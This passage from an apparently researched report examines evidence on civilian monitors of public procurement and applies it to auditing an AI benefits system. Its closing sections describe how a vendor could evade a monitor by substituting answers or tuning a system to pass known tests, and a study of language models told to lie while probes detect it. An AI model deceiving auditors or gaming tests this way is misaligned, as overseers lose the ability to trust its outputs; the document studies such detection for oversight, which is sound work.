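Transparency International does not explain what the study compared, so these numbers are hard to interpret. If it compared different years, the market may have changed in between. If it compared tenders with and without witnesses, the witnesses may have been at the larger ones, which tend to attract different bidders. The rise in bidders is more believable than the savings, because anyone can count bids, and companies might well compete more readily when they expect a fair hearing. Estimating the savings means guessing what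 the price would have been without a witness. Cruz-Rubio mentions attempts to avoid tying the programme to such figures, though early estimates suggested both direct and indirect savings.

Independent experts reviewed the programme in 2018, after it had run for 14 years. Their main criticism of its effectiveness was that witnesses concentrated on bidding. Witnesses had no formal role when specifications were written, when officials can rig a purchase by tailoring them to one company, or during delivery, when the company can supply less than it promised. The experts also found that the government had no mechanism for following up witnesses' recommendations and did not regularly evaluate the programme's results.

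Monitoring that concentrates on bidding would fail for AI. In the benefits example, the tender would end before the system had judged any claims. A witness who left then could report only on whether the city had chosen the vendor fairly, and a vendor could win fairly with a system that treats irregular wages as a sign of fraud.

The reviewers wanted witnesses to start at the planning stage, continue through delivery and make more use of technology. Cruz-Rubio reports a suggestion that witnesses might be able to follow delivery if they worked online instead of in person. This would suit software better than dams, because a monitor can read a system's logs remotely but can't inspect concrete remotely. The reviewers also proposed appointing witnesses at random. If the smaller purchases that got a witness were chosen by lot, researchers could compare them with those that didn't, much as in randomised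 trials of monitoring elsewhere.

### Evidence that is "largely anecdotal"

By 2015 Transparency International had two decades of experience with integrity pacts, and it commissioned Beke and colleagues to assess what the pacts had achieved. The reviewers surveyed the organisation's national chapters and outside experts, conducted 24 interviews, and visited Bulgaria, Hungary and Latvia. They thought pacts had "arguably" reduced corruption and improved procurement, but called the evidence "largely anecdotal".

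Few studies of the impact of integrity pacts were available, and those usually covered a single initiative with its own peculiarities. Prevention is hard to measure because a bribe that nobody paid leaves no trace. Civil society groups with little money had not always documented their work, so there was often no baseline for measuring change. Even where something had improved, it was difficult to attribute the improvement to the pact, since elections, economic crises and other controls were also having effects.

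Beke and colleagues nevertheless concluded that pacts "effectively contribute" to preventing corruption. The wording is stronger than the finding, because they judged prevention by comparing the transparency a project achieved with the transparency the law required. They found that pacts make purchases more transparent, and perhaps that this transparency discourages bribery. They also counted media coverage, public perception and the absence of scandals as signs of wider impact, but an absence of scandals could mean either that officials behaved well or that the monitor missed something.

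The savings they examined have the same problem as those on the M6. Italian authorities credited pacts with savings of 30 per cent, calculated as expected cost minus actual cost, so an inflated estimate would make any pact appear to save money. Latvia's National Library cost much less than planned, and the authority and the construction supervisor both praised the monitor's role. But the supervisor, a specialist company, was itself checking the price and quality of more than 40,000 items on the site, so Beke and colleagues reasonably declined to attribute the saving to the pact.

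One anecdote from the same library is quite persuasive, though. The construction company adopted a code of conduct and a whistleblowing system, using Transparency International's templates. Its representatives told the reviewers that they had done so only because of the pact, and that the expense made them reluctant to do it again unless forced. A company trying to please the monitor would hardly have said this. The pact seems to have changed what the company did, although nobody showed that either measure prevented any corruption.

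### Berlin's airport

The integrity pact for Berlin Brandenburg airport had most of the features that advocates of such pacts recommend. In 2004 the leaders of Berlin and the surrounding state of Brandenburg told the publicly owned airport company to ask Transparency International's German chapter for advice, and in 2005 the company adopted the pact. According to *Integrity Pact case study in Germany*, every bidder had to sign it, and the winners remained bound by it during construction. The construction magazine ENR reported that a company that violated the pact could lose its contract or be fined.

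The chapter shortlisted candidates for monitor. The airport company picked one of them, a respected retired procurement official, and paid him under an arrangement designed to protect his independence. The chapter continued to advise but had no formal role in the contracts. The company was reluctant at first but came to value the monitor's help in resolving certain claims.

Despite this, by 2013 the project faced continuing delays and reports of corruption and irregularities. The chapter and the monitor questioned the company and recommended more openness, but the chapter found the company's answers inadequate. In March 2015 the chapter announced it was ending the collaboration. The airport, initially priced at €2.4 billion, had still not opened.

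*Integrity Pact case study in Germany* presents this as a case in which a pact failed to prevent corruption but was instrumental in revealing it, though the events it describes support a weaker claim. The chapter and the monitor responded to reports of corruption after they appeared, and the paper does not describe the monitor uncovering a particular fraud. By leaving, the chapter did show the public that it no longer trusted the project, but it left ten years after the pact began.

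Pacts risk getting credit whatever happens, because the monitor can be said to have prevented problems if a project goes well and exposed them if it goes badly. Jiang makes a version of this claim about pacts in general, arguing that even where delays or higher costs were unavoidable, the pact made the reasons clear. That may often be true, but showing it in each case requires pointing to something the public would not have known without the monitor.

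By 2021 Transparency International was using the airport to argue for civic monitors. It attributed almost a decade of delays to a lack of technical knowledge, poor budgeting and repeated changes to the plans, and said that adding a monitor can prevent such problems. Its article doesn't mention that the airport company had adopted a pact, with an independent monitor, in 2005.

The causes that the article lists are mostly failures of competence. Another project with a pact, a hospital in Bremen, also finished late and over budget. The Basel Institute on Governance reports that a parliamentary inquiry found no corruption there. The pact may have prevented corruption, or there may have been none to prevent. In either case, a monitor looking for dishonesty would have had little to report.

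This matters more for AI than for airports, because the benefits system can stop one valid claim in a hundred without anyone taking a bribe. The vendor may have tested it carelessly, or the city may have bought a system designed for a different group of claimants. A pact copied from construction would commit everyone to behave honestly, but the system could keep making the same mistake even if they all did.

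### Monitors on software projects

A few pacts have covered software, and they are the nearest precedent for monitoring AI. Transparency International's accounts of the three software pacts in the European pilot describe monitors reading tender documents, organising consultations and settling disputes, but not running the software to see whether it worked. The accounts are short and may omit a test by an expert on one of the teams, but testing was evidently not a central part of the job.

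In the Czech Republic, the software was MS2014+, an online system for managing European subsidies. The pact covered the ministry's €133,304 contract for a technical supervisor of the system, but not the contract to build it. The monitor made 18 recommendations, mostly technical ones about bidder requirements and contract terms. The ministry and the contractor satisfactorily addressed a large majority of them, and the monitor found no significant risk of corruption.

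Only one company bid. Transparency International lists among the achievements that the ministry resolved all concerns about restricted competition. That may be true, but a single bid doesn't suggest much competition. The monitor checked that the ministry chose the supervisor properly, and the supervisor, which had the technical skill, checked the system. The Latvian library divided the work between its monitor and its construction supervisor in a similar way. A city could do the same with AI by paying a testing company to examine the benefits system while the civil society group made sure that the testers were independent and published their findings. The group would depend on the testers' work, so it would still need someone who could judge the quality of the tests.

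An earlier pact in Bulgaria comes closest in subject to the benefits example. From July 2012 to October 2013, Transparency International's Bulgarian chapter monitored the labour ministry's purchase of work on a data exchange system for social security. The contract was worth only €46,000, and Beke and colleagues class it as IT consultancy. The chapter also had pacts on a motorway and on children's care homes at about the same time. When it assessed the results, it reported more transparency and publicity, especially in the preparations before bidding, which officials normally make in private. These results concern the purchase and don't show whether the exchange sent the right person's data to the right office, which is what matters to someone waiting for a payment.

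#### A platform that nobody bought

Romania's education ministry planned to spend €34.8 million on a national platform that would hold pupils' grades and test results centrally and serve 2.25 million pupils and 180,000 teachers. Transparency International's Romanian chapter and the Institute for Public Policy, a Romanian research group, signed a pact with the ministry in September 2017. Their team of nine included two procurement experts, three outside IT experts and staff with experience in education.

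The monitoring team studied whether the platform was needed and what the schools would get from it. It proposed changes to the terms of reference (the document that tells bidders what to build) so that restrictive conditions would not exclude suitable companies. The ministry adopted the changes and, at the team's suggestion, agreed to analyse the market and hold consultations. In September 2020 the team and the ministry held a debate with student representatives, followed by meetings with teachers and parents.

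In December 2020 the ministry was ready to launch the tender but had to withdraw it after comments from the national procurement agency. The ministry then updated the tender documents to reflect recent technology. The pact ended in late 2021, after four years, before the tender was launched.

So three IT experts spent their time on a system that did not yet exist, though their work may still have been useful. Asking students, teachers and parents what they need before buying software is sensible, and a ministry in a hurry might have skipped it. For an AI system, this is also the easiest time to ask whether the city should automate a decision at all. But the monitors had been reviewing the tender documents for years, and the procurement agency's comments still forced the ministry to withdraw the documents. The monitors were also gone before any software existed, so the project doesn't show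 whether they would have been good at examining it.

#### A dispute about quality

The same two groups followed Romania's digital library through to delivery. The culture ministry wanted to digitise more than 550,000 items from over 30 museums, libraries and archives and put them in an online catalogue. The project had a budget of €11.5 million. The monitors watched separate purchases of software, servers, scanning equipment and office hardware, and brought in outside experts in procurement, IT and culture.

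Before the tenders, the team reviewed the case for the project and asked the ministry to clarify ambiguous requirements and loosen restrictive ones. It detected no irregularities in the bidding or the awards. Delivery took longer than expected, and the contractor's performance fell short of the quality the ministry wanted.

The monitors urged the contractor to comply with the contract and sat in on its discussions with the ministry. Transparency International credits their presence with keeping these discussions moderate and focused on the public interest. The ministry and the contractor agreed on more time at no extra cost. This was probably much better than a lawsuit or starting again with another company, as Transparency International argues.

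This is the only software case in which monitors faced a problem that an AI monitor would surely face, a buyer who thought the system wasn't good enough. The monitors mediated between the ministry and the contractor. Transparency International reports that this increased trust between the two, but its account includes no independent measurement of how far the platform fell short or whether it later improved.

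Mediation works when the buyer can see the defect and complains about it. Someone at a culture ministry can open a catalogue and find that a manuscript is missing. If the benefits system wrongly stops a claim, it looks to the city the same as a claim that was rightly stopped, and the city may be pleased with the savings. With no dispute to settle, the monitor would have to discover the problem itself, by submitting invented claims or rechecking a sample of real ones.

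#### Contractors who would not sign

Under another Romanian pact, the Romanian Academic Society, a research group, monitored three sets of contracts for surveys, training and publicity in a programme that helps public bodies use EU funds. Romanian law does not allow outsiders to follow the evaluation of bids as it happens. The evaluation was over by the time the group could comment, so the authority could not act on most of the group's 69 recommendations. A city buying AI could easily face the same two obstacles.

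The group also waited until the three companies had won before asking them to sign the pact. Unlike the bidders for Mexico's El Cajón dam, they had little to lose by refusing. One signed, and the group monitored its contract through delivery. The other two had no secret technology to protect and refused only because they did not want the extra administrative work.

Engaging the public was also difficult. Transparency International found that some of the pilot's projects, especially those meant to improve administration, were too technical or intangible for the affected communities to get involved. Construction is easier to follow, and in Bulgaria the monitor of a motorway tunnel set up a website where nearby residents could report problems, anonymously if they wished, and attach photographs and map locations. The monitor passed their questions to the road authority and published the answers.

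Claimants can upload their refusal letters, although a scoring error itself can't be photographed. One letter proves little because the city refuses some claims correctly, but fifty from people with irregular wages would let the monitor test whether the software scores such claims wrongly. This would work only if the city said in its letters that software had played a part.

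## What controlled studies found

Controlled studies compare monitored projects with similar ones that had less monitoring or none, a comparison that programme records lack. None of the studies below tested an integrity pact, and no contract gave the monitors their role. The monitors were villagers, volunteers or civil society groups, sometimes backed by a government auditor.

### Village roads in Java

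*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared two ways of preventing the misuse of road-building funds, in an experiment across 608 Indonesian villages in 2003 and 2004. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel, using a government grant that was typically around US$8,800.

One measure tested was a government audit. In 283 villages chosen at random, officials learned before road construction began that the central audit agency would definitely audit the project. In other villages, the chance of an audit was about 4 per cent. The auditors checked the accounts, inspected the road and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Prosecutions were rare, but officials caught stealing often had to return the money in public.

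The other approach was closer to civilian monitoring. Officials had to account for their spending at a series of village meetings, which had to approve each account before the next instalment of the grant arrived. Anyone could attend in theory, but Javanese villagers consider it rude to come uninvited, and the village head sent the invitations. Olken arranged for 300 or 500 extra invitations to go out in each of 401 villages. In about half of these, an anonymous comment form came with the invitation, and a member of the research staff read a summary of the comments at the meeting.

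Olken estimated how much money had gone missing by comparing what the village reported spending on each road with an estimate of what the road had really cost. Once a road was finished, engineers dug ten holes, 40 centimetres square, at random points and measured the sand, rock and gravel inside. Together with the road's length and width, these measurements gave the total quantity of each material. Surveyors collected prices from suppliers and buyers outside the village, and asked workers what the project had paid them.

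Some material disappears honestly, for example when sand blows off a truck. The team therefore built four 60-metre test roads, measured the materials before laying them, and later had engineers dig and measure in the usual way. Nobody had stolen anything from these roads, so any shortfall showed how much loss was normal. After this correction, an average of about 24 per cent of spending was missing. (Strictly, the measure is the difference between the logarithms of the reported and estimated costs. A figure of 24 per cent means that a village reporting $100 had really spent about $79.)

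The guaranteed audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28 per cent to 20. Olken's 2005 draft of *Monitoring Corruption* puts the reduction at 8.5 points for the roads alone and 9.1 with culverts and other small works included, although one version of the analysis gave only 4.8 for the roads. In the draft, Olken estimates that the benefits exceeded the costs by about $250 a village. Some villages were audited during construction, and others only after Olken's engineers had finished measuring. The reduction was similar in both groups, so the threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors corrected.

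The auditors mostly found procedural faults and seldom caught anyone stealing, which may explain why so much money still went missing. Officials also adapted to the audits, which did not check who got paid work on the road. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to get this work. The average villager's chance was about 30 per cent.

The invitations raised attendance by about 15 people per meeting, or 40 per cent. But missing spending fell by only 1.5 to 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Only about 3 per cent of the meetings led to serious action on the problems raised, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back.

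The average effect was small because the invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 18 points but had no effect on missing materials, and materials were a much bigger part of the budget. Olken's explanation is that a worker gains personally by complaining about missing wages, while a thin layer of gravel harms everyone a little, so each villager can leave the complaining to someone else. It is less likely that villagers didn't know about the missing materials, because their suspicions matched the missing materials better than the missing wages.

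Someone whose benefits claim is wrongly stopped by software is more like the unpaid worker than the road user. Olken suggests that citizens may be better at monitoring things like subsidised food or medical care, where each person has something to lose. Claimants would have a motive to complain, but unlike the unpaid worker, who knows what the project owes him, they may not know that the refusal was a mistake.

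### Audits and invitations together

Olken assigned the audits and the invitations separately, so some villages had both, some had one and some had neither. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in a reanalysis also titled *Monitoring Corruption*, used this to ask whether the audits had discouraged villagers from monitoring. They found that participation cut missing spending by 8 to 10 percentage points in villages without a guaranteed audit, and by almost nothing in villages with one. The pattern is clearest where children carried the invitations home from school:

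| Share of spending missing | No extra invitations | Invitations sent through schools |
|---|---|---|
| No guaranteed audit | 30.3% | 21.2% |
| Guaranteed audit | 19.2% | 20.1% |

On these figures, invitations worked about as well as an audit, and doing both was no better than doing one. Gonzalez and colleagues calculate that participation was almost three times as cost-effective as auditing. People in audited villages were less likely to attend meetings, speak or raise problems, perhaps because they expected the auditors to catch any theft without their help.

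This paper is a draft, and its finding needs more caution than Olken's main result. The finding comes from dividing the villages into smaller groups after the original results were known, which makes it easier to find a chance pattern. The invitations did little where neighbourhood heads handed them out, with or without an audit, probably because the heads favoured their supporters. Olken had found the same weakness in the comment forms, which reduced missing spending only when schools distributed them.

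If the reanalysis is right, a city that can afford only one civilian monitor should assign the monitor to an AI system that no auditor examines. The problem with the neighbourhood heads suggests that the department running the system shouldn't choose which claimants the monitor hears from.

### Letters to Peruvian mayors

In an experiment in Peru, the monitor was an established civil society group, as it would be under most integrity pacts. In 2015 Peru's housing ministry helped 200 districts pay for roads, pavements, markets and sports courts. For *Guardians of Accountability*, Lagunes (2019) randomly chose half of the districts, whose mayors received four letters over fourteen months. Proética, Transparency International's Peruvian chapter, wrote first to say that it was monitoring a particular project and would share its results with the comptroller general, the national audit authority.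 The comptroller then wrote to confirm that the two were working together. A year later both wrote again, and Proética pointed out any irregularities it had found. All the mayors had been reminded at the start to publish project data, and those in the other districts received nothing else.

Proética worked mainly from satellite images and INFObras, a public website where the law requires districts to register the cost and progress of their projects. A monitor under an integrity pact would normally have access to much more information. But Proética had the backing of the comptroller, whose audits could lead to an official's suspension or dismissal, and few monitors under a pact have had that kind of support.

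Nearly two years after the first letter, 85 per cent of the monitored projects and 87 per cent of the others were complete, so the letters don't seem to have slowed the work. The monitored projects also cost less, but published summaries give different figures for the saving. *The Oversight of Corruption and Inefficiency in Local Public Works in Peru* (Kamur) puts it at roughly 15 per cent, and *Can Government and Civil Society Unite to Combat Corruption?* (Smith 2017) puts it at 51 per cent.

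The two figures come from different drafts of the same study. Lagunes's 2017 draft of *Guardians of Accountability* compared the median cost of each group, without adjusting for differences between the projects, and found a difference of 51.39 per cent. The 2019 draft compared average costs, adjusted for those differences, and found a saving of 297,900 soles (about $91,000) a project, or 15.05 per cent. Both drafts analyse 196 projects and report the same unadjusted difference in average cost, 455,370 soles, so the percentages differ because the drafts used different statistics. If 297,900 soles is 15.05 per cent, the unadjusted difference would be about 23 per cent of the same base. Kamur gives 15 per cent for both amounts, but it is correct only for the adjusted one.

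The adjustment matters because the monitored group happened to have cheaper projects. Their budgets averaged 2.4 million soles, against 3.1 million for the others, a bigger gap than the unadjusted saving. The monitored group also had more markets and fewer projects that combined a road with a pavement. A plain comparison of final costs mixes the effect of the letters with the effect of these differences, so 15 per cent is the better estimate.

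That estimate is still fragile, because the saving is no longer statistically significant if Lagunes leaves out one very expensive project in the unmonitored group, or adjusts only for the characteristics on which the groups clearly differed. The final version, *Scaling Up*, is a chapter of Lagunes's 2021 book *The Eye and the Whip*. The chapter's abstract repeats that monitored projects cost less and finished at a similar rate, but gives no percentage. The letters probably saved money, though the amount is quite uncertain. They did not need to save much to cover the experiment's cost, which was at most $130,000, or about $1,300 per monitored project.

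The cost data are also weak because districts enter their own figures in INFObras, and a mayor who knew that Proética was reading them had a reason to report lower costs. Underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole saving, because auditors have a legal duty to check the entries and the result also held in data from the economy ministry. The monitored districts may instead have built worse roads, which is harder to rule out. Smith reports no perceptible change in quality, but 20 of the 21 projects that Lagunes and Proética visited were in the monitored group, leaving only one unmonitored project for comparison.

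The experiment also can't separate Proética's influence from the comptroller's, because every monitored district heard from both. Lagunes combined them deliberately after an earlier trial in the Mexican city of Querétaro. Taylor's (2023) review of the book, *Paul Lagunes, The Eye and the Whip*, describes how officials there learned that an outsider was checking their work on some of 100 building applications. They responded only after their boss spoke to them about it eight weeks later, which implied that he might punish poor work. A third trial audited tax assessments of 211 properties in New York without any threat of punishment and found no effect. Lagunes and his co-author infer that any corruption there was too well contained for their methods to detect, but the lack of a threat would explain the result equally well.

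### Volunteers with a checklist

Peru's comptroller also runs a programme that sends ordinary citizens to inspect public works. They visit the site, complete a simple technical survey and take photographs. Their findings can lead to sanctions against the public body in charge. The programme covers only works budgeted below 10 million soles, about $3 million.

*Digital Government and Corruption* (Pierri and Lafuente, 2020), a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, used this limit to estimate the programme's effect, a method called regression discontinuity. A project with a budget of 9.9 million soles should be much like one with 10.1 million, except that only the cheaper one can have citizen monitors. If cost overruns change abruptly at the limit, the monitors are the likely reason.

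Pierri and Lafuente found significantly lower cost overruns on works that public bodies had outsourced to construction firms, but no significant effect on how long the works took. They call the analysis preliminary. It applies best to projects near the limit of 10 million soles, so it shows little about very small ones, and it assumes that no other rule changes at that limit. The bank was helping to fund improvements at the comptroller's office, so it had some interest in a good result.

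Both Peruvian studies found that monitoring lowered costs and didn't change the pace of work. This is mildly encouraging for AI, because a city that buys a benefits system is also outsourcing work to a company. But a system can come in under budget and still misjudge claims, so evidence about service quality is more relevant. Pierri and Lafuente summarise several trials that measured quality.

| Place and service | What citizens did | Result |
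|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, roads | Volunteers recruited by Integrity Watch Afghanistan, a civil society group, monitored construction | Better roads, according to the researchers' engineers |
| Uganda, rural health services | Communities monitored their local services | Fewer deaths among children under five, though not in ethnically divided communities |
| India, village schools | Villagers learned about their school committees, and some also graded the schools | No increase in monitoring and no effect on learning |
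| Brazil, school buildings | Residents sent reports from construction sites through a phone app, and mayors' offices heard about delays | No effect on construction |

In Brazil, politicians did not respond to individual requests, and in India, parents could do little about a bad school except complain. Both cases support Lagunes's view that a monitor needs the backing of someone with the power to punish. Teaching people how government works may also turn them away from official channels. *The Perverse Effects of Civic Education* (Sexton 2017) found that workshops of this kind in Peru reduced participation in local budget meetings and increased support for protest.

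The Afghan trial does not fit Lagunes's argument well, because the monitors belonged to a civil society group and the consequences seem to have come from the villagers. Word of the monitors' findings spread informally, and evidence of corruption could set off protests. The trial covered only 22 roads, five of them unmonitored, so it is weaker evidence than the Indonesian experiment. Protests are also easier to organise over a road that a whole village uses than over scoring errors that affect scattered claimants who have never met.

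### What an AI contract would have to add

The successful studies had something concrete to measure, such as gravel or cost, and most had an authority that could punish officials. The benefits system could get the measurement fairly cheaply by having experienced caseworkers decide a random sample of stopped claims again by hand, the equivalent of digging holes in a road. Suppose the system stops 500 claims a month, 100 of them wrongly. If caseworkers recheck 100 of the 500, they should find about 20 mistakes, and their estimate for the month would usually fall between 65 and 135, which is precise enough to tell a serious problem from a trivial one.

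Two details of Olken's method are worth copying. The villages did not hear about the engineers until they arrived, so nobody could prepare a good stretch of road. The monitor should likewise draw the sample of claims itself, without warning the vendor. It also needs an equivalent of Olken's test roads, because caseworkers make mistakes too. It could mix in claims whose correct answers it already knows and measure how often the caseworkers get them wrong.

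The hiring of relatives in Java shows the risk of relying on one number. If the monitor counts only wrongly stopped claims, the city could improve the count by leaving doubtful claims undecided for months, so the monitor should also record delays.

In the Indonesian and Peruvian programmes, the auditors had authority over the officials who spent the money. An AI contract doesn't come with an equivalent authority. In the benefits example, the city can penalise the vendor, but the monitor watches the city too, and nobody in the contract has authority over the city. The adjudicator proposed earlier settles disputes about access to documents and has no power over the decisions themselves.

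The Peruvian experiment suggests an inexpensive addition. When the contract begins, the national audit office or the data protection authority could tell the city in writing that it will read the monitor's reports and may act on them. The authority need not be especially intimidating. Letters from Peru's comptroller seem to have had an effect, even though the courts had followed up only a few hundred of the nearly seven thousand criminal charges it had initiated.

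The audit office may also do better by supporting the monitor than by running a full audit alongside it. In Java, villagers seem to have done less when government auditors did the checking. In Peru, the comptroller left much of the checking to Proética and promised to consider the results. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question, but a city could start with the Peruvian arrangement because it costs less.

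The studies therefore support only part of the premise that civilian monitors have improved public works. Monitors have probably reduced costs where an authority was ready to act on their findings, but the evidence that they improve quality is thinner and more mixed. The studies also followed projects that came to an end, such as the Javanese village roads, which were finished within months. A city might use its benefits system for ten years, and Olken warns that an audit's effect may fade if officials get to know the auditors well enough to bribe them.

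## How much of the model a monitor needs to see

A road contract describes the finished road, including its width and gravel depth, so a monitor with the tender file can visit the site and check the road against that description. One stretch of road is usually much like the next, so Olken's engineers could judge a whole road from a few small holes.

An AI system's documents mostly describe how a company made it, which doesn't settle how it behaves. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider what an auditor could learn from the training data (the examples from which the model learned), the training procedure, and the model's "skeleton" (its design without the numbers it learned). All three are informative. Around 2017, for example, part of Facebook's procedure for ranking posts gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like", which amplified emotional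 content. The company didn't detect the problem until 2019, and an auditor who had read the procedure might have questioned the weighting earlier.

But the same data and procedure can produce many different models, some fairer or more accurate than others. The differences can come from details as small as the random numbers used to start training. A vendor could therefore give the monitor of the benefits system complete and honest documents, and the monitor still couldn't work out whether the system would stop a particular warehouse worker's claim because of irregular wages.

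Older government software is easier to check by reading its code. In 2018 Civio, a Spanish civil society group, asked for the source code of BOSCO, the program that decides who gets a discount on electricity bills. Civio's *Transparency of public-sector algorithms at stake* (2025) describes the refusal and the appeals that followed. Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to release the code in September 2025, and according to Civio's *This is the landmark ruling that sets a new standard* (2025), the court held that neither national security nor intellectual property automatically justifies withholding it. BOSCO applies eligibility rules that people wrote, so a programmer who reads the code can work out how it will treat an application. The code of a trained model mostly specifies how to combine the applicant's details with learned numbers called weights, and without the weights a programmer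 can tell little about who gets the money. A city that offers its monitor "the source code" of such a system may be offering much less access than it seems to.

So the monitor needs some access to the trained model itself, and the amount is open to negotiation.

### Four kinds of access

The usual names for the levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines them for AI and adds a category for the material around a model.

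Black-box access lets the monitor only send inputs to the system and read its outputs. The monitor of the benefits system could write 500 pairs of invented claims. The claims in each pair would be identical, except that one claimant earns steady wages and the other earns the same yearly total in irregular amounts. If the system stopped 20 of the claims with steady wages and 60 of the others, the wage pattern would be the cause of the difference. The monitor would not need to know how the system works. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car. They think every auditor should have at least this much access, partly because such access reveals few trade secrets and partly because the same test works after the vendor rebuilds the model.

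A monitor limited to sending test claims learns only about the claims it thinks to send. If a fault affects one claim in a thousand, or about ten claimants a month, a test with 1,000 invented claims would miss it more than a third of the time, even if those claims closely resembled real ones. The monitor also can't examine the parts of the system separately, so it may not know whether the model or a simple filter in front of it stopped a claim. And a vendor that knows the test claims can adjust the system to pass them without fixing its faults.

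Grey-box access adds a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible answer. Suppose the benefits system scores each claim from 0 to 1 and refuses those above 0.5. If irregular wages raise a typical score from 0.2 to 0.4, the system will approve both claims in most pairs, and the decisions alone will look fair. A monitor with access to the scores would see that one more small oddity could get a person with irregular wages refused. The monitor would probably also need far fewer test claims to find this than it would from decisions alone.

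A monitor with white-box access can see everything inside the model, including the weights, the activations (the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer) and the gradients, which show how the answer would change if those numbers changed slightly. It can also train the model further and observe how its output changes. This access is most useful when the model is simple. If the benefits system uses a traditional statistical score, someone with little expertise could look up the weight on irregular wages in a minute. A large language model has billions of weights, and the methods for interpreting them are still imperfect.

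White-box access can still provide evidence that questions and answers can't. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter its users' politics. Black-box tests can only collect examples in which it doesn't. If nothing in the chatbot's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones, that is stronger evidence that it won't treat them differently. A monitor could check in the same way whether the benefits model has inferred claimants' nationality from other details, even though the form has no question about it.

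Outside-the-box access covers source code, documentation, training data and the company's own test results. It doesn't include the model, so a monitor with all of this material still couldn't run a claim through the model. This access mainly helps the monitor explain a fault and decide where to look. The training data might show, for instance, that the model learned from past fraud investigations, and that caseworkers had investigated people with irregular wages far more often than others.

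#### What the Rotterdam files revealed

Journalists have examined one real benefits system with nearly all of this material. Rotterdam used a model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud, drawing on details such as their mental health history, their relationships and the languages they spoke. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, spent two years seeking the training data, the model file and the code. It asked governments across Europe for similar material, and only Rotterdam provided a model file, after a year of negotiation. The reporters got the training data by luck, because officials had unknowingly left it in the source code of some charts, according to The Markup's *it takes a small miracle to learn basic facts about government algorithms* (2023).

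In an account for the Pulitzer Center, the reporters explain that this access let them prove discrimination by ethnicity and gender and show readers how it worked inside the model. Invented claims might have been enough to prove the discrimination, but not to explain it. The city told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether the model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. A monitor with a right to see internal tests would have received no bias results from either of them, but a monitor that could query the model could have run the missing test itself.

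### Access, data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, tested two common assumptions about access, that a deeper view is always better and that it is the main thing an auditor lacks. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as the auditor. They varied, in combination, how far into the model the probe could see, how much data it had, and how much computing power it had, measured by the probe's size. They repeated each combination 64 times. The results differed considerably across the three audit tasks.

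#### Measuring a fairness gap

One task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups. The measure was the gap between the model's average predictions for each group:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0 |

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small models to sort cases into two classes, using artificial data with five input variables, and designed them to have a wide range of gaps. The probe had to estimate each model's gap using between 4 and 100 queries and the model's answers to them.

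Larger probes reduced the average error by 2 to 10 percentage points, depending on how many queries they had. For all but the smallest probes, more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points. Seeing the model's internals reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the model's outputs, so the auditor mainly needs enough of them.

A monitor with black-box access wouldn't need a probe for this, because it could subtract one average from the other. Suppose the benefits system stops 5 per cent of claims from people with steady wages and 8 per cent of those from people with irregular wages. With 50 test claims from each group, the margin of error on the 3-point gap is about 10 points, so the sample is too small to detect the gap reliably. With 1,000 from each group the margin is about 2 points, and with 10,000 it is 0.7. A contract that grants access to the system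 but limits the monitor to a hundred queries would therefore not let it reliably detect a gap of this size.

The contract should also settle what the monitor has to prove. Cen and Alur suggest treating an audit as a statistical test whose starting assumption works like a legal presumption. Suppose the monitor sends 1,000 claims from each group and measures a gap of 1.5 points, with a margin of 2. The true gap could be anything from zero to 3.5 points. With this result, the monitor fails to prove its case if the contract presumes that the system is fair, but the vendor fails if it has to prove that the gap is below 2 points. New York City's law on automated hiring tools illustrates the need to define the test, since its rules require "statistically significant" audits but leave key parts of that requirement unclear.

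A gap between two groups' averages doesn't prove unfairness, since one group may make more mistakes on its forms. The monitor should also compare pairs of claims that differ in a single detail, which avoids this problem.

#### Catching a substituted answer

Another task was to catch a developer who secretly runs a different query from the one the auditor sent and reports that query's answer. In the benefits example, the monitor might submit a claim from someone with irregular wages, and the vendor might return the system's decision on a similar claim from someone with a salary.

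This time the researchers trained 1,500 small classifiers. For each query they chose a substitute that was as similar as possible but got the opposite answer with about the same confidence. Then they used the probe to predict which answers were honest.

They scored the probes by AUROC, which is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen substituted answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector scores 1, and one that guesses scores 0.5.

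Probes given only the model's decisions scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries, because an answer of "approved" looks the same whichever claim it belongs to. Adding the raw score behind the decision raised the average by 0.08. The layer of the model nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still contains traces of the claim the developer really used. These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, although this includes probes trained on a single query per model. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

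Two years earlier, Cen and Alur wrote that black-box results are guaranteed to match how a system behaves in practice. That is true only if the answers come from that system, which a monitor can't check if it sees only the answers.

However, a monitor has options that the probes lacked. The city could run the test copy on its own computers, where the vendor can't swap the answers. The monitor could also submit invented claims through the ordinary application form, or compare the copy's decisions with the live system's logs. These precautions need the city's cooperation but no access to the model's internals, and I expect most vendors would find them easier to accept than giving that access.

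#### Detecting a lie

For the remaining task, Goyal and colleagues used four large language models that anyone can download, with between 24 and 72 billion parameters. In the training data, a user asked the model whether a simple statement was true, such as whether Bishkek is a city. Hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to decide whether the reply was a lie. These are the average AUROC scores across the four models, for the largest probe:

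| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| The probability of each word as well | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer as well | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Six internal layers as well | 0.94 | 0.99 |

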